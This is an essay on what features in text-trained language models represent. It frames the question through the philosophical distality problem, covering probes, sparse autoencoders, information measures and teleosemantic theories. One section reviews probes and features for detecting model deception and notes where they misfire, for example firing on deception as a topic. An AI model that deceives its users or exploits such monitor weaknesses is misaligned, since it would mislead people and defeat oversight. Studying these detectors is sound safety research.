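# What features in text-trained models are about: the distal content problem

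## The chain from a cat to a feature

The distal content problem for language models is how to say what a model's internal states are about when the world has reached the model only through writing or pictures. Suppose an analyst finds a pattern of activity that appears in a model when a passage mentions cats, and labels it "cat". If the model has only received text, the pattern might be about cats, pictures of cats, the word "cat", or the things people say when they talk about cats. The animal is "distal", meaning far from the model along the chain of causes, and the written word is "proximal", meaning near to it.

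### Where the label comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens in the passage to each vector, so the vector for "it" can come to reflect which noun "it" stands for. At the end, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Training repeats this over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The penalty at each position is −log P(next token), which has no term for cats.

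After this stage, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens, because the objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internal states to find out what they are about.

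Researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the network's internal activity that become active for a recognisable kind of input or output. They also use "feature" for a property of the input itself, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects to this double use because it confuses the thing that carries a content with the content it carries. Here, "feature" means the internal pattern.

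One way to find a feature is to train a probe. A researcher collects a set of passages about cats and a set about other things, records the activity vector x at some layer for each passage, and fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·x + b), a number between 0 and 1, predicts which set a passage came from. The weights w define a direction. If the probe classifies new passages well, the layer's activity contains information that distinguishes the two sets. But the researcher chose the sets, and the probe could be detecting some difference between them other than whether they are about cats.

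A sparse autoencoder needs no piles. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activity vector from a large dictionary of directions while using few of them at a time. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the activity of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the rebuilt vector is x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Training minimises

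‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖,

so the autoencoder pays for inaccuracy and also, at a rate set by λ, for every feature it switches on. The largest of their three autoencoders had about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

The team labelled features after finding them, by looking at the texts that activated each one most strongly and describing what those texts had in common. For some features, they also had another model grade how well activating passages fitted the description. They labelled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge" this way. All five passages they print for it contain that phrase, so a label naming the phrase would fit them as well as one naming the bridge. The feature is also active on pictures and, more weakly, on similar bridges and other monuments, which counts against reading it as a feature for the phrase alone. Still, the label is an analyst's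 summary of a set of inputs, and the model never receives an actual bridge as input.

### The links

A cat sits on a wall. Someone sees it, or sees a photograph of it, has a thought about it, and writes a sentence containing the word "cat". Software cuts the sentence into tokens, the model processes them, and the feature becomes active:

cat → sight or photograph → writer's thought → word → token → feature

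The chain from a cat to a feature is messy, because most people who write about cats have also read about them, and a novelist's cat may not be based on a real animal. The chain also runs at two different times. During training, many people's writing about many cats helped shape the weights that make the feature what it is. When the model is in use, one person's sentence about one cat activates the feature. Millière and Buckner think the training corpus arguably connects a model to the world, though indirectly. That connection passes through every link between cats and the feature, so it isn't by itself a reason to think the feature is about cats rather than the word "cat".

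A similar problem arises for people. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the path from a dog to a viewer's brain state, through the reflected light and the image on the retina. They ask why one point on this path, and not the others, should determine what the brain state represents. This is the distality problem, which philosophers faced well before language models existed.

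### Four candidates and their mistakes

A state's content determines what would make the state correct or mistaken, and at least in principle we can use this to tell the candidates apart.

If the feature is about cats, its activation is an error whenever the input doesn't concern a cat. A manual for the Unix command `cat`, which prints the contents of files, might cause that error, and so might a photograph of a plush toy. If the feature is about cat images, activating on the photograph may be correct, since the toy looks like a cat in a picture, but activating on plain prose is always an error. In a model trained only on text, the feature would then be wrong nearly every time it activated, which is a good reason to reject cat images as its content. They remain a serious option for a model that also takes images as input.

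If the feature is about the word "cat", it is correctly active on a Unix manual's entry for the `cat` command, and it is wrong if it is active on "tabby" or inactive when the word "cat" appears. Of the candidate contents, human talk of cats is the one for which errors are hardest to show. A feature with that content is wrong if it is active when nobody is discussing cats, but false statements about cats don't make it wrong.

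Four inputs bring out the differences. The table gives what a feature with each content would do if it never erred.

| Input | Cats | Cat images | The word "cat" | Human talk of cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It purred, washed a paw and went back to watching the mouse hole." | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| "'Cat' has three letters." | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| "A cat always lands on its feet." | active | inactive | active | active |
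| A photograph of a cat, with no caption | active | active | inactive | inactive |

The columns for cats and for human talk of cats differ only in the last row, where the input is a picture. For a model that can't take pictures, no input in the table distinguishes the two.

The false sentence that cats always land on their feet doesn't help determine what a single "cat" feature is about, because that feature doesn't represent where cats land. The sentence becomes useful only if the model also has a larger state that links cats to always landing on their feet. That state would be mistaken if it were about cats, since cats sometimes land badly, but correct if it were about what people say about cats. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether, and how, models build states whose content is a whole proposition.

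The table is also hard to apply because real features make errors. If the "cat" feature is active on "'Cat' has three letters", it could be a feature for the word working correctly or a feature for the animal activating by mistake, and an analyst would observe the same thing in either case.

### Information is not yet content

A state carries information about something when it makes that thing more probable, so a feature carries information about cats when P(cat | feature active) is higher than P(cat). This is a weak relation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. A state can also carry information about several things at once. In their example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an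 edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture. Likewise, an active "cat" feature makes it more likely that the word "cat" is nearby, that the writer had cats in mind, and that somewhere there was a cat.

A text model computes its features from tokens alone. By the data-processing inequality, a feature therefore cannot carry more information about the cat, or about the writer's thought, than it carries about the tokens, which are closest to it in the chain. If every state were about whatever it carried the most information about, every feature in a text model would be about tokens.

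Defining content by information alone also leaves no room for mistakes. Millière and Buckner describe a frog whose neural state is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state is about whatever reliably causes it, it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog is never wrong. Likewise, a "cat" feature that is sometimes active on plush toys would be about cats-or-plush-toys, and its activation on a plush toy would not be an error.

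So most theories require more, usually that the system uses the information and that the state has the function of carrying it. Researchers can test for use by removing the information and seeing what changes. In Millière and Buckner's example, a probe reads from a model's activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the researcher then removes that information and checks whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. They add that passing both tests does not show that the state can be right or wrong about number, which requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track. For the "cat" feature, the tests also give the same result for several links in the chain, because a model that uses information about cats to continue a sentence is also using information about the word and about how people talk.

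### Labels that people act on

If a feature labeled "cat" turns out to represent the word "cat" rather than the animal, the mistake does little harm. The same mistake matters more for other labels, where the feature could plausibly represent the word. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* lists both specific tokens and semantic patterns among the things that sparse features often correspond to.

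In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that seem to be about reasoning actually track it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most into text that contained no reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the features became markedly more active. For the remaining features that they analysed, they had a language model write chatty non-reasoning text that activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine. The language model also reworded real reasoning so that the feature switched off. No feature met their strict criteria for tracking reasoning.

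Their explanation is that reasoning takes many forms, which spread across many directions in the network's activity, while a habitual word such as "wait" occupies one. The sparsity penalty most affects content that is spread across many directions, and in their simplified model the recovered part of that content shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The same explanation would apply to cats, because there are many ways to write about a cat but one very common word for it.

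Labels can also fail when the subject is present but the feature is inactive. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling the ones that activated a feature, and counted how often the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with clear descriptions, only 82 (6%) were active on half of the new passages or fewer. But the test is lenient, because the new passages can repeat the same words. In the paper's example of a watermelon feature, the new sentences all contain "watermelon", so the purring passage would be a harder test.

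For a "deception" feature, it matters in practice which link in the chain the feature is about. Developers would like an alarm that goes off when a model misleads its user in an innocent-looking message and stays off when a model helps a novelist write a con artist. A feature that tracks deceiving would work as that alarm, but one that tracks writing about deceiving could miss the first case and go off in the second. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with lying and deception but cautioned against reading much into them, since knowing about lies is different from telling them.

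Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty and tested it on more realistic cases. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They also found that it sometimes fires because deception is the topic, even when there is no intent to deceive. The 1% rate doesn't cover that error, because it was measured only on chat unrelated to deception.

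*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) offers a more favourable reading, concluding that such probes detect intent and not patterns tied to particular content. Training on different kinds of factual statement made little difference, accounting for 2.5% of the variance in performance. This rules out a probe that responds only to a specific topic, such as blue whales, the subject of one of the training sentences, but it is weaker evidence that the probes detect intent. The dishonest examples begin with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person, so a direction that represents deception as a theme of the text would separate them from the honest ones equally well, whatever the facts concerned. The examples are also role play, which Williams and colleagues list with jokes, fiction and honest error as ways of saying something false without lying. On the standard philosophical definition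 that they cite, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, and it is disputed whether models have intentions at all.

*Among Us* (2025), a study of models playing a social deception game, found two sparse-autoencoder features that were good at detecting deception, but changing their activity did not make the model lie less. We would expect this if the features detected that a text was deceptive but played no part in producing the deception, though a badly chosen intervention could give the same result.

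## Why causes and correlations do not settle what a state is about

Philosophers first met the distality problem in theories of animal perception, where light and nerves connect objects to mental states. According to the simplest of these theories, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a type of mental state is about whatever reliably causes it. Some thoughts are about cows, on this theory, because cows reliably cause them. But a cow causes such a thought by producing a cow-shaped pattern on the retina, and that pattern causes the thought just as reliably. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, notes that nobody accepts the crude theory and that more refined theories have the same problem.

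The standard example is a toad. Its midbrain contains a cluster of cells, labelled T5(2), that become active when a worm crawls past:

worm → light → pattern on the retina → activity in the optic nerve → T5(2) cells

The crude theory gives no reason to prefer the worm to any of the other links. If anything, the nearer links are more reliable causes. A worm in the dark leaves the cells inactive, while a worm-shaped pattern on the retina would activate them even with no worm present.

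Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects, not light waves or retinal images, which is a reason to deny that the cells are about the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) supports this with an argument from behaviour. Someone who sees a chair across the room must represent a solid object at a distance, since otherwise they would not try to walk over and sit on it. The argument is weaker for a toad, because fixed wiring from retinal pattern to lunge could produce the same snap at a worm without the toad representing the worm. It is weaker still for a model that only produces text, because the model never acts physically on the things it writes about, such as cats.

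### Why better conditions do not help

The frog's state, which is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees, raises a different problem, because flies and bees cause it on different occasions. A theorist can try to exclude the bees by counting only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This doesn't help the theorist choose between the worm and the retinal pattern, because both are present on the same occasion, even under normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point about hearing a dog, where the candidates include the bark, the vibration of the eardrum and the movement of a small bone in the ear.

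Fodor's improvement on the crude theory also fails to pick out the right link in the causal chain. He proposed that mistaken causes depend on the right one. Foxes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause them if foxes stopped, so the thoughts are about dogs. But suppose dogs cause the thought only through one particular look. If that look stopped causing the thought, dogs would stop causing it too. If dogs changed their appearance, however, the old look would still cause the thought whenever something else had that look. The dog's power to cause the thought therefore depends on the look's power, and not the other way round, so by Fodor's test the thought is about the look.

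Real dogs have many looks and sounds, any of which can cause the thought. There is then no single connection that all the others depend on, so the test gives no answer.

### Which object, and which property of it

Philosophers also disagree about how the toad represents the worm. Karen Neander thinks the T5(2) cells mean that a small, elongated object is moving in the direction of its length. Others think they mean that something edible is present, or that a worm is. Garson calls this the "vertical" problem and distinguishes it from the distality problem. These philosophers agree that the state is about the object in front of the toad, but they disagree about which of its properties the state represents.

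The two disputes need different tests. If an experimenter drags a strip of card lengthwise past the toad, the active cells are correct on Neander's reading but mistaken if they mean "worm" or "edible". They are also correct if they are about the retinal pattern, so this test doesn't distinguish Neander's reading from the retinal one. Shining a worm-shaped pattern directly onto the retina, with nothing in front of the toad, would distinguish them, because the active cells would be correct only on the retinal reading.

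The same holds for a "cat" feature. An analyst who finds that it is also active on passages about dogs and hamsters may relabel it "pet". The new label names a different property but does not solve the distality problem, because the feature might still be about pets, the word "pet" or the way people talk about pets.

### Why biological function does not remove the problem

Teleosemantics is the family of theories in which content depends on what a state or mechanism was selected or trained to do. In Neander's version, a state is about worms if some mechanism has the function of producing that state in response to worms. A mechanism's function is whatever its ancestors did that led natural selection to favour them. Unlike the crude theory, teleosemantics allows for error, because a mechanism can fail to perform its function, as a damaged heart fails to pump.

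But when ancestral toads caught a worm, their visual mechanism produced T5(2) activity in response to both the worm and a worm-shaped pattern on the retina. Garson points out that the mechanism therefore has both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories gives the natural reply that objects in the world matter to an organism and its sensory states do not. This is true, but it doesn't help if function depends on what selection favoured, because a toad whose cells ignored worm-shaped retinal patterns would have starved just as surely as one whose cells ignored worms.

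The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the difficulty using bacteria that are harmed by oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which align with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into oxygen-free sediment. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. The magnets have made a mistake if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field, since the magnets indicate the sediment by indicating the field.

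Adding a second sense does not settle whether the bacteria's internal state is about the sediment or the cues they use to find it. Suppose the bacteria could also find the sediment by its darkness. Their internal state would no longer be about the magnetic field alone, but it could still be about "this magnetic direction or dim light", and on that reading the bacteria that died still misrepresented nothing. Dretske, Neander and Schulte each proposed a further condition to favour the distal link in the causal chain.

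### Why information favours the nearest link

Purely probabilistic theories try to single out one link in the causal chain using only the probabilities that connect a state to its possible causes. On Dretske's early theory, a state carries the information that there is a dog only if P(dog | state) = 1. Such a state can never be wrong about dogs, so later theorists compared probabilities instead. Artiga and Sebastián examine several of these theories, including Marius Usher's, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. On Usher's theory, a state R is about S if S makes R more probable than any other cause does, and R makes S more probable than any other state does. A "mammal" state is not about dogs, even if dogs activate it more than anything else does, because a "dog" state is better evidence of a dog.

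The method resembles how neuroscientists look for the stimulus that a cell responds to most strongly, and how analysts label a feature from the passages that activate it most.

The trouble is the data-processing inequality, the reason why a text model's feature can't carry more information about cats than about tokens. It is stated in terms of mutual information, which for two variables is defined as

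I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

and measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when they are independent. Take a simplified chain from a cat (C) to a writer's thought (T), the word "cat" (W) and a feature (F), in which each link depends on earlier ones only through the link just before it. The inequality then gives

I(F; W) ≥ I(F; T) ≥ I(F; C).

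The proof is short. The information that F carries about the word and the thought together can be divided in two ways:

I(F; W) + I(F; T | W) = I(F; T) + I(F; W | T).

The term I(F; T | W) is the information the feature still carries about the thought once we know whether the word is there. It is zero in this chain because the thought affects the feature only through the word. The last term, I(F; W | T), can't be negative, so I(F; W) is at least as large as I(F; T). The same argument, applied to the thought and the cat, shows that the feature carries at least as much information about the thought as about the cat.

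Invented numbers can illustrate how large the gaps can be. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages. Of those 1,000 activations, 990 follow the word "cat", 900 come from a writer who was thinking of cats, and 200 come from a writer with a cat nearby. Comparing the links also requires knowing how common each one is across all the passages. If a fifth of all the passages came from writers with a cat nearby, chance alone would predict 200 in 1,000, and the feature would carry no information about nearby cats. The table therefore adds totals, also invented, that fit the chain.

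| Link | Passages with it, of 100,000 | Of these, feature active | Information the feature carries about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "cat" | 1,100 | 990 | 0.074 bits |
| A writer thinking of cats | 2,000 | 900 | 0.050 bits |
| A cat near the writer | 2,400 | 200 | 0.004 bits |

Because this feature is inactive 99% of the time, nothing can provide more than 0.081 bits of information about whether it is active. Knowing whether the word is present provides 92% of that maximum, knowing whether the writer was thinking of cats provides 61%, and knowing whether a cat was nearby provides 5%.

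The activity of the layer just before the feature is an even nearer link in the causal chain than the word, so the feature carries at least as much information about that activity as about the word.

### The wrong distance

Artiga and Sebastián call this the wrong distality attribution problem. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that most neuroscientists think represents faces. Suppose a network there is active when a face is present, and a face is the most likely thing to be present when the network is active. Cells in the thalamus, which is closer to the eye, are also active whenever a face is in view. The network will normally depend more strongly on those cells than on faces, so according to the probabilistic theories, it represents the activity of those cells. Excluding brain states would still leave "face-looking thing" as a candidate for what the network represents.

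They distinguish this from the problem of having too many candidates, which arises if a state represents everything it makes more probable. Comparative theories improve on this by narrowing the candidates to one, but that one is at the wrong distance.

A defender can reply that a state that means "face" will correlate better with faces than with things that look like faces. Artiga and Sebastián doubt this because we recognise faces by their looks, so the state should correlate at least as well with the look. Eliasmith, whose theory they also criticise, adds a rule that a state can't represent anything connected to it by an internal computation. They object that the rule still allows photons and face-looking things as candidates, and that it wrongly denies that some states represent other states of the brain or body. Applied to a language model, the rule would prevent a "cat" feature from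 representing earlier layers but would still allow it to represent the word on the page.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, complain that Artiga and Sebastián assert their main claim without arguing for it, and supply a proof. They use the same kind of chain, in which each link makes the next more probable and matters to later ones only through it. In the notation used above, their result for the word and the thought is

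P(F | T) − P(F) = [(P(W | T) − P(W)) / (1 − P(W))] × [P(F | W) − P(F)].

The fraction is below 1 whenever the thought does not guarantee the word. In the invented example, the word raises the probability of the feature by 0.89, from 0.01 to 0.90. The thought makes the word only 50% likely, so the fraction is about 0.49 and the thought raises the probability of the feature by 0.44. The effect shrinks again with each step back along the chain, and a cat nearby raises the probability of the feature by only 0.07.

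Roche and Sober tested eight simple probabilistic theories, 240 combinations of them, and versions based on correlation and on mutual information. Only one of the eight allowed a state to be about the middle link of a chain. On that theory, a state is about whatever is most probable given the state. In a distribution they constructed, the middle link has a probability of 0.676 given the state, compared with 0.632 for the nearer link and 0.637 for the farther one.

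This theory avoids favouring the nearest link in the causal chain only because it ignores how common each candidate is in general. Suppose that, of 1,000 passages that activate the "cat" feature, 990 contain the word "cat" and 995 come from writers who have met a cat. The theory then favours the writer's having met a cat over the word, although nearly all writers have met a cat, including those writing about tax. The theory also leaves no room for mistakes. "A cat or a fox" is always at least as probable as "a cat", so under this theory a state can never be about cats and mistaken when a fox causes it. None of the eight theories or their combinations solves both the nearest-link problem and the problem of mistakes. A further formula, which compares squared probabilities, solves both in their weakest form, but Roche and Sober find the squaring hard to justify. The formula also fails once they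 add the ordinary assumption that cats and foxes each make the state more probable.

Artiga and Sebastián also object to theories on which a state's content depends on how common things are. Some harmless flies have evolved to look like honeybees, and a predator's "bee" state may respond equally to both. If the flies outnumber the bees, a fly is usually what activates the state. Such a theory could then imply that the state represents flies, but the predator avoids the insect when the state is active, which would make no sense if the state meant harmless food. They add that, on these theories, killing some bees could change what a frog's state is about.

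In a language model, the inequality holds for the word "cat" only if the feature depends on the text through that word alone. A feature that is equally active on "cat", "tabby" and the sentence about purring and the mouse hole can carry more information about the writer's thought than about whether the word "cat" appears. Similarly, the toad's neural activity can carry more information about the worm than about any one retinal pattern, because a worm produces different patterns at different distances and angles, and no single pattern accounts for most of the activity.

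This does not solve the problem for probabilistic theories, because someone who thinks a state is about its nearest cause can combine the alternatives into one. The toad's state would then be about "this pattern or that pattern or that one", and the feature would be about the whole set of passages that activate it. The inequality always holds for a text model's whole input. Probability alone gives no reason to prefer one distant cause to a long list of nearby ones.

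Artiga and Sebastián suggest appealing to function, since a state can correlate best with something near and still have the function of representing something far away. But they see a problem for information theorists: if states regularly represent something other than what they correlate with most strongly, it is unclear how the correlation helps determine their content.

### Links too far out

The causal chain also extends back past the cat to its mother, the people who first kept cats, and the animals from which cats evolved. Without these there would have been no cat to write about, so the crude causal theory gives no better reason to stop at the cat than at the retina. Measures of information at least decline as the chain goes further back. The theory that favours the most probable candidate lacks even this reason to prefer the cat, because any cat certainly had a mother, which makes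 the mother at least as probable as the cat.

The philosopher Carolyn Price called this the "far-out" version of the distality problem. Garson discusses an example from Schulte in which certain insects turn red whenever they eat potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. Potassium causes the redness, which causes the retinal pattern, which causes the T5(2) activity. The activity could be about something red or something rich in potassium. A rule that favours the more distant cause implies that it is about potassium, which the toad can't see.

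Garson denies that this is a distality problem. He argues that everyone agrees the toad represents the insect, and that the dispute is over whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. His argument is convincing for the potassium, which is inside the insect, but less so for the insect's mother or the soil the potassium came from, which are separate objects. A rule that moves content outward from the retina still needs some basis for stopping at the insect.

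With text, the farthest link in the causal chain behind a word may not be the kind of thing the word names. The chain behind "cat" leads back to animals, but the chain behind "unicorn" leads back only to earlier stories, pictures and thoughts. If a feature were always about the farthest link, a "unicorn" feature would be about the oldest of these.

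## Proposed rules for which link in the chain is represented

A rule for choosing one link has to pick the worm and exclude both the pattern on the toad's retina and earlier causes such as the worm's parents. Dretske, Fodor, Neander and Schulte tried to find such a rule by looking at how a state comes about. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea also look at what the animal does with the state.

All six theories are meant to explain content that a state has without anyone interpreting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that signs such as "%" and the red octagon at a road junction get their meanings from social arrangements. Shea (2018) similarly suggests in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that "cat" is about cats because the word makes people think about cats. Thoughts can't all work like this, since each would need a further thought to give it meaning. On these theories, if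 a feature is about cats, some fact about the model has to make it so, not an analyst's label.

### Several routes to one state

Dretske conceded in 1986 that a bacterium with a single magnetic detector has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". He thought animals with more than one way of detecting a thing were different. Garson illustrates the idea with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which is enough to put it into the same internal state, R:

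snake → sight of the snake → R

snake → sound of the snake → R

Either the sight or the sound of the snake alone produces R, so R can't be about either one. Both routes have the snake in common.

As with the bacteria, someone who favours near causes can answer that R is about "this sight or that sound". Dretske replied that some animals learn. If the rat comes to associate a smell with rattlesnakes, the smell will produce R too, and later a vibration in the ground might. At any given time there is a complete list of the sensations that produce R, but the list grows as the rat learns. So if R's content stays the same throughout the rat's life, none of these lists can be that content.

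An opponent can reject that "if" and say that R's content changes whenever the list does, and Dretske's own wording allowed for two contents, one that changes and one that doesn't. Garson thinks this was a slip. In teleosemantics content follows function, and evolution gave rats a mechanism for producing R in response to whatever sensations they learn to associate with it, not to one particular list. But this still describes the function in terms of sensations. To conclude that R represents the snake, one has to add that the learning mechanism spread among rats because the sensations it recruited usually came from snakes. That is a claim about what helped the rats, and the number of routes to R doesn't establish it.

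Learning also makes mistakes hard to define. Suppose the rat meets a snake under a creosote bush, and afterwards the smell of creosote produces R. We would like to say that the rat is wrong when it smells creosote with no snake there. A critic can say that the rat has acquired one more route to R, and that R is now about snakes or creosote. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argued that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to establish that a state can misrepresent. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds that theories that base content on an animal's past persistently face this kind of tension, struggling to give a state a definite content while leaving room for it to be wrong. He proposes a forward-looking theory instead, designed to suit accounts of the mind as a system that predicts its own input.

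A worm can produce many retinal patterns in a toad, and Dretske counted different signs within one sense as different routes, so the toad meets the first half of his rule. But if the wiring between the retina and the T5(2) cells never changes, the list of patterns is closed, and the rule doesn't exclude that list as what the cells represent.

### Which connection depends on which

Fodor wanted a rule that made no use of history. According to Slater, Dretske looks at how a state acquired its function, while Fodor looks at which causal connections currently depend on which. Fodor wanted to explain mistakes, and his rule works well enough for foxes that cause "dog" thoughts. It fails for nearer causes because the distant cause's connection to the thought depends on the nearer cause's, as with the dog and its look. If a toad's cells responded to a single retinal pattern, the rule would therefore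 choose the pattern and not the worm.

A real worm produces many patterns, so its connection to the cells doesn't depend on any single one. But it does depend on all of them together, so a critic can say that the cells represent the whole collection.

A defender of Fodor could borrow Dretske's point about learning. A rat that has learned to use a smell as a sign of snakes will presumably stop using it once the smell no longer goes with snakes, so the smell's connection to R depends on the snake's connection to R. But if snakes lose their smell, the smell will still produce R until the rat relearns. To get the right answer, the defender has to count what would happen after relearning, which makes the rule about the rat's history again.

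Slater also objected that Fodor's account of mistakes is circular. Fodor treats a mistake as the misapplication of a mental symbol, and she argued that the idea of applying a symbol depends on the concepts he was trying to explain.

### From effect to cause

Neander accepts that the toad's visual system has both functions, responding to worms and responding to patterns of light, so she needs a way to choose between them. Her rule is that a state is about C and not Q if Q carries information about C but C doesn't carry information about Q. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm but not the reverse, so the T5(2) cells are about the worm.

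"Information" can't mean raising a probability here, because that relation runs both ways. By Bayes' theorem,

P(C | Q) / P(C) = P(Q | C) / P(Q),

so if worm-shaped patterns make worms more probable, worms make worm-shaped patterns more probable by the same factor. The asymmetry has to come from the order of causes. An effect carries information about its cause, on Neander's usage, and the cause carries none about its effect. In practice, then, her rule is to take everything the mechanism has the function of responding to and choose whatever is farthest back.

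Schulte's insect, which turns red when it eats potassium, is a counterexample to Neander's rule. Redness carries information about potassium and not the reverse, so by the rule the toad's perceptual state should be about potassium. But Neander holds that perceptual states are about visible features, such as a worm's shape and motion. Garson concludes that she has to change the rule or accept that perception can be about hidden properties.

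Another part of her theory may offer a way out. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out her test for which property of an object an animal responds to. The cells respond to an object's being D, and not to its being Q, if

- an object that was D but not Q would have activated them, and
- an object that was Q but not D would not have.

Cardboard with the right shape and motion activates the T5(2) cells even though it isn't food, and food with the wrong shape or motion doesn't activate them. By the same test, the toad represents the insect's redness rather than its potassium, since it would snap at a red insect with no potassium and ignore a potassium-rich one that wasn't red. The test works as long as redness and potassium are two properties of one object. But Schulte could describe the case as two events, in which the insect eats potassium and then turns red.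 Neander's rule would then select the eating instead of the redness.

### Constancy

Schulte keeps Neander's account of function but changes how to choose among the candidates. He starts from constancy mechanisms, which produce the same internal state for one external property even when the sensory input varies. For example, a white sheet of paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room. The toad has such a mechanism for size. An object 1 cm high activates its T5(2) cells both when the retinal image is 2 degrees high (at a distance of about 29 cm) and when it is 32 degrees high (at less than 2 cm). The object is present whenever the cells work properly, but no single retinal pattern is, so Schulte infers that the system's function is to respond to the object rather than to any one pattern.

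Balthazar points out that this argument works only if the patterns varied during the toad's evolution. Suppose a species has a working constancy mechanism, but its ancestors lived in such uniform conditions that their prey always produced the same pattern. That pattern was then present every time, just as the prey was, so the argument gives no reason to exclude it, even if the descendants later move somewhere with more varied conditions. Balthazar calls this a minor objection and expects that Schulte could adjust the theory to meet it. But it shows that the argument depends more on the variety of past inputs than on the mechanism's abilities.

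The long list of patterns is still a candidate, as it was for Dretske. Schulte excludes it with a second condition, that the content is the most natural cause, meaning the least disjunctive one, which takes the fewest "or"s to describe. When two causes are equally natural, his third condition makes the more immediate one the content, so the toad's state is about the red speck and not the potassium.

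Garson objects to all three conditions. He says the argument from constancy repeats Dretske's argument that when many inputs lead to one state, the state is about their common cause. That argument applies equally to a snake-detecting state that sight, sound and touch can each produce, whereas constancy mechanisms, as far as Garson can tell, operate within a single sense. So Schulte has given no reason for his narrower requirement. Schulte could answer that he only set out to explain perception. Garson grants that the disagreement may then be about method, and prefers the more general theory.

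Garson objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc. Schulte adds it because the theory would give the wrong answer without it, while Dretske only has to observe that some animals go on learning new signs. This seems right, but the condition gives an answer for a toad that never learns a new sign, and Dretske's rule doesn't. Garson finds the immediacy condition plausible but unnecessary, since he thinks the potassium case concerns which property of the insect the toad represents. He recommends combining Dretske's many routes with Neander's account of function.

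A more serious objection comes from how constancy mechanisms work. The light that a surface sends to the eye is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by its reflectance, the proportion that it reflects. The eye receives only this product, so a white object in dim light can look the same to it as a grey object in bright light. When the light from the two is exactly the same, that light alone is not enough to tell which object it came from. Vision scientists call this an inverse projection problem. Balthazar uses an example with two surfaces that fill the whole field of view, a white one (A) with a reflectance of 1 and a middle-grey one (B) with a reflectance of 0.5.

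| Lighting | Light from A | Light from B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on both surfaces | 6 | 3 |
| 3 on both surfaces | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 on A, 9 on B | 3 | 4.5 |

Suppose an animal's visual system treats the brightest region in view as white and judges everything else relative to it. When the lighting drops from 6 to 3, the light from each surface halves, but A still looks white and B still looks grey, which is an example of constancy. In the last row the lighting is uneven, and the animal sees the grey surface as white.

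This animal is in a certain state when it sees white. Whenever that state is correct, there is a white surface in front of the animal, and a region of the incoming light is brighter than the rest. This relative brightness is a property of the light, not the surface, and can be described without listing separate cases. The absolute brightness varies, as Schulte's argument requires, but the relative brightness doesn't, so the argument fails to exclude it. The same problem arises beyond toy mechanisms. A visual system has only the incoming light to work with, so it has to rely on some feature of the light that stays the same when the surface does. Balthazar finds this strategy behind many models of colour constancy, from early ones to current statistical ones.

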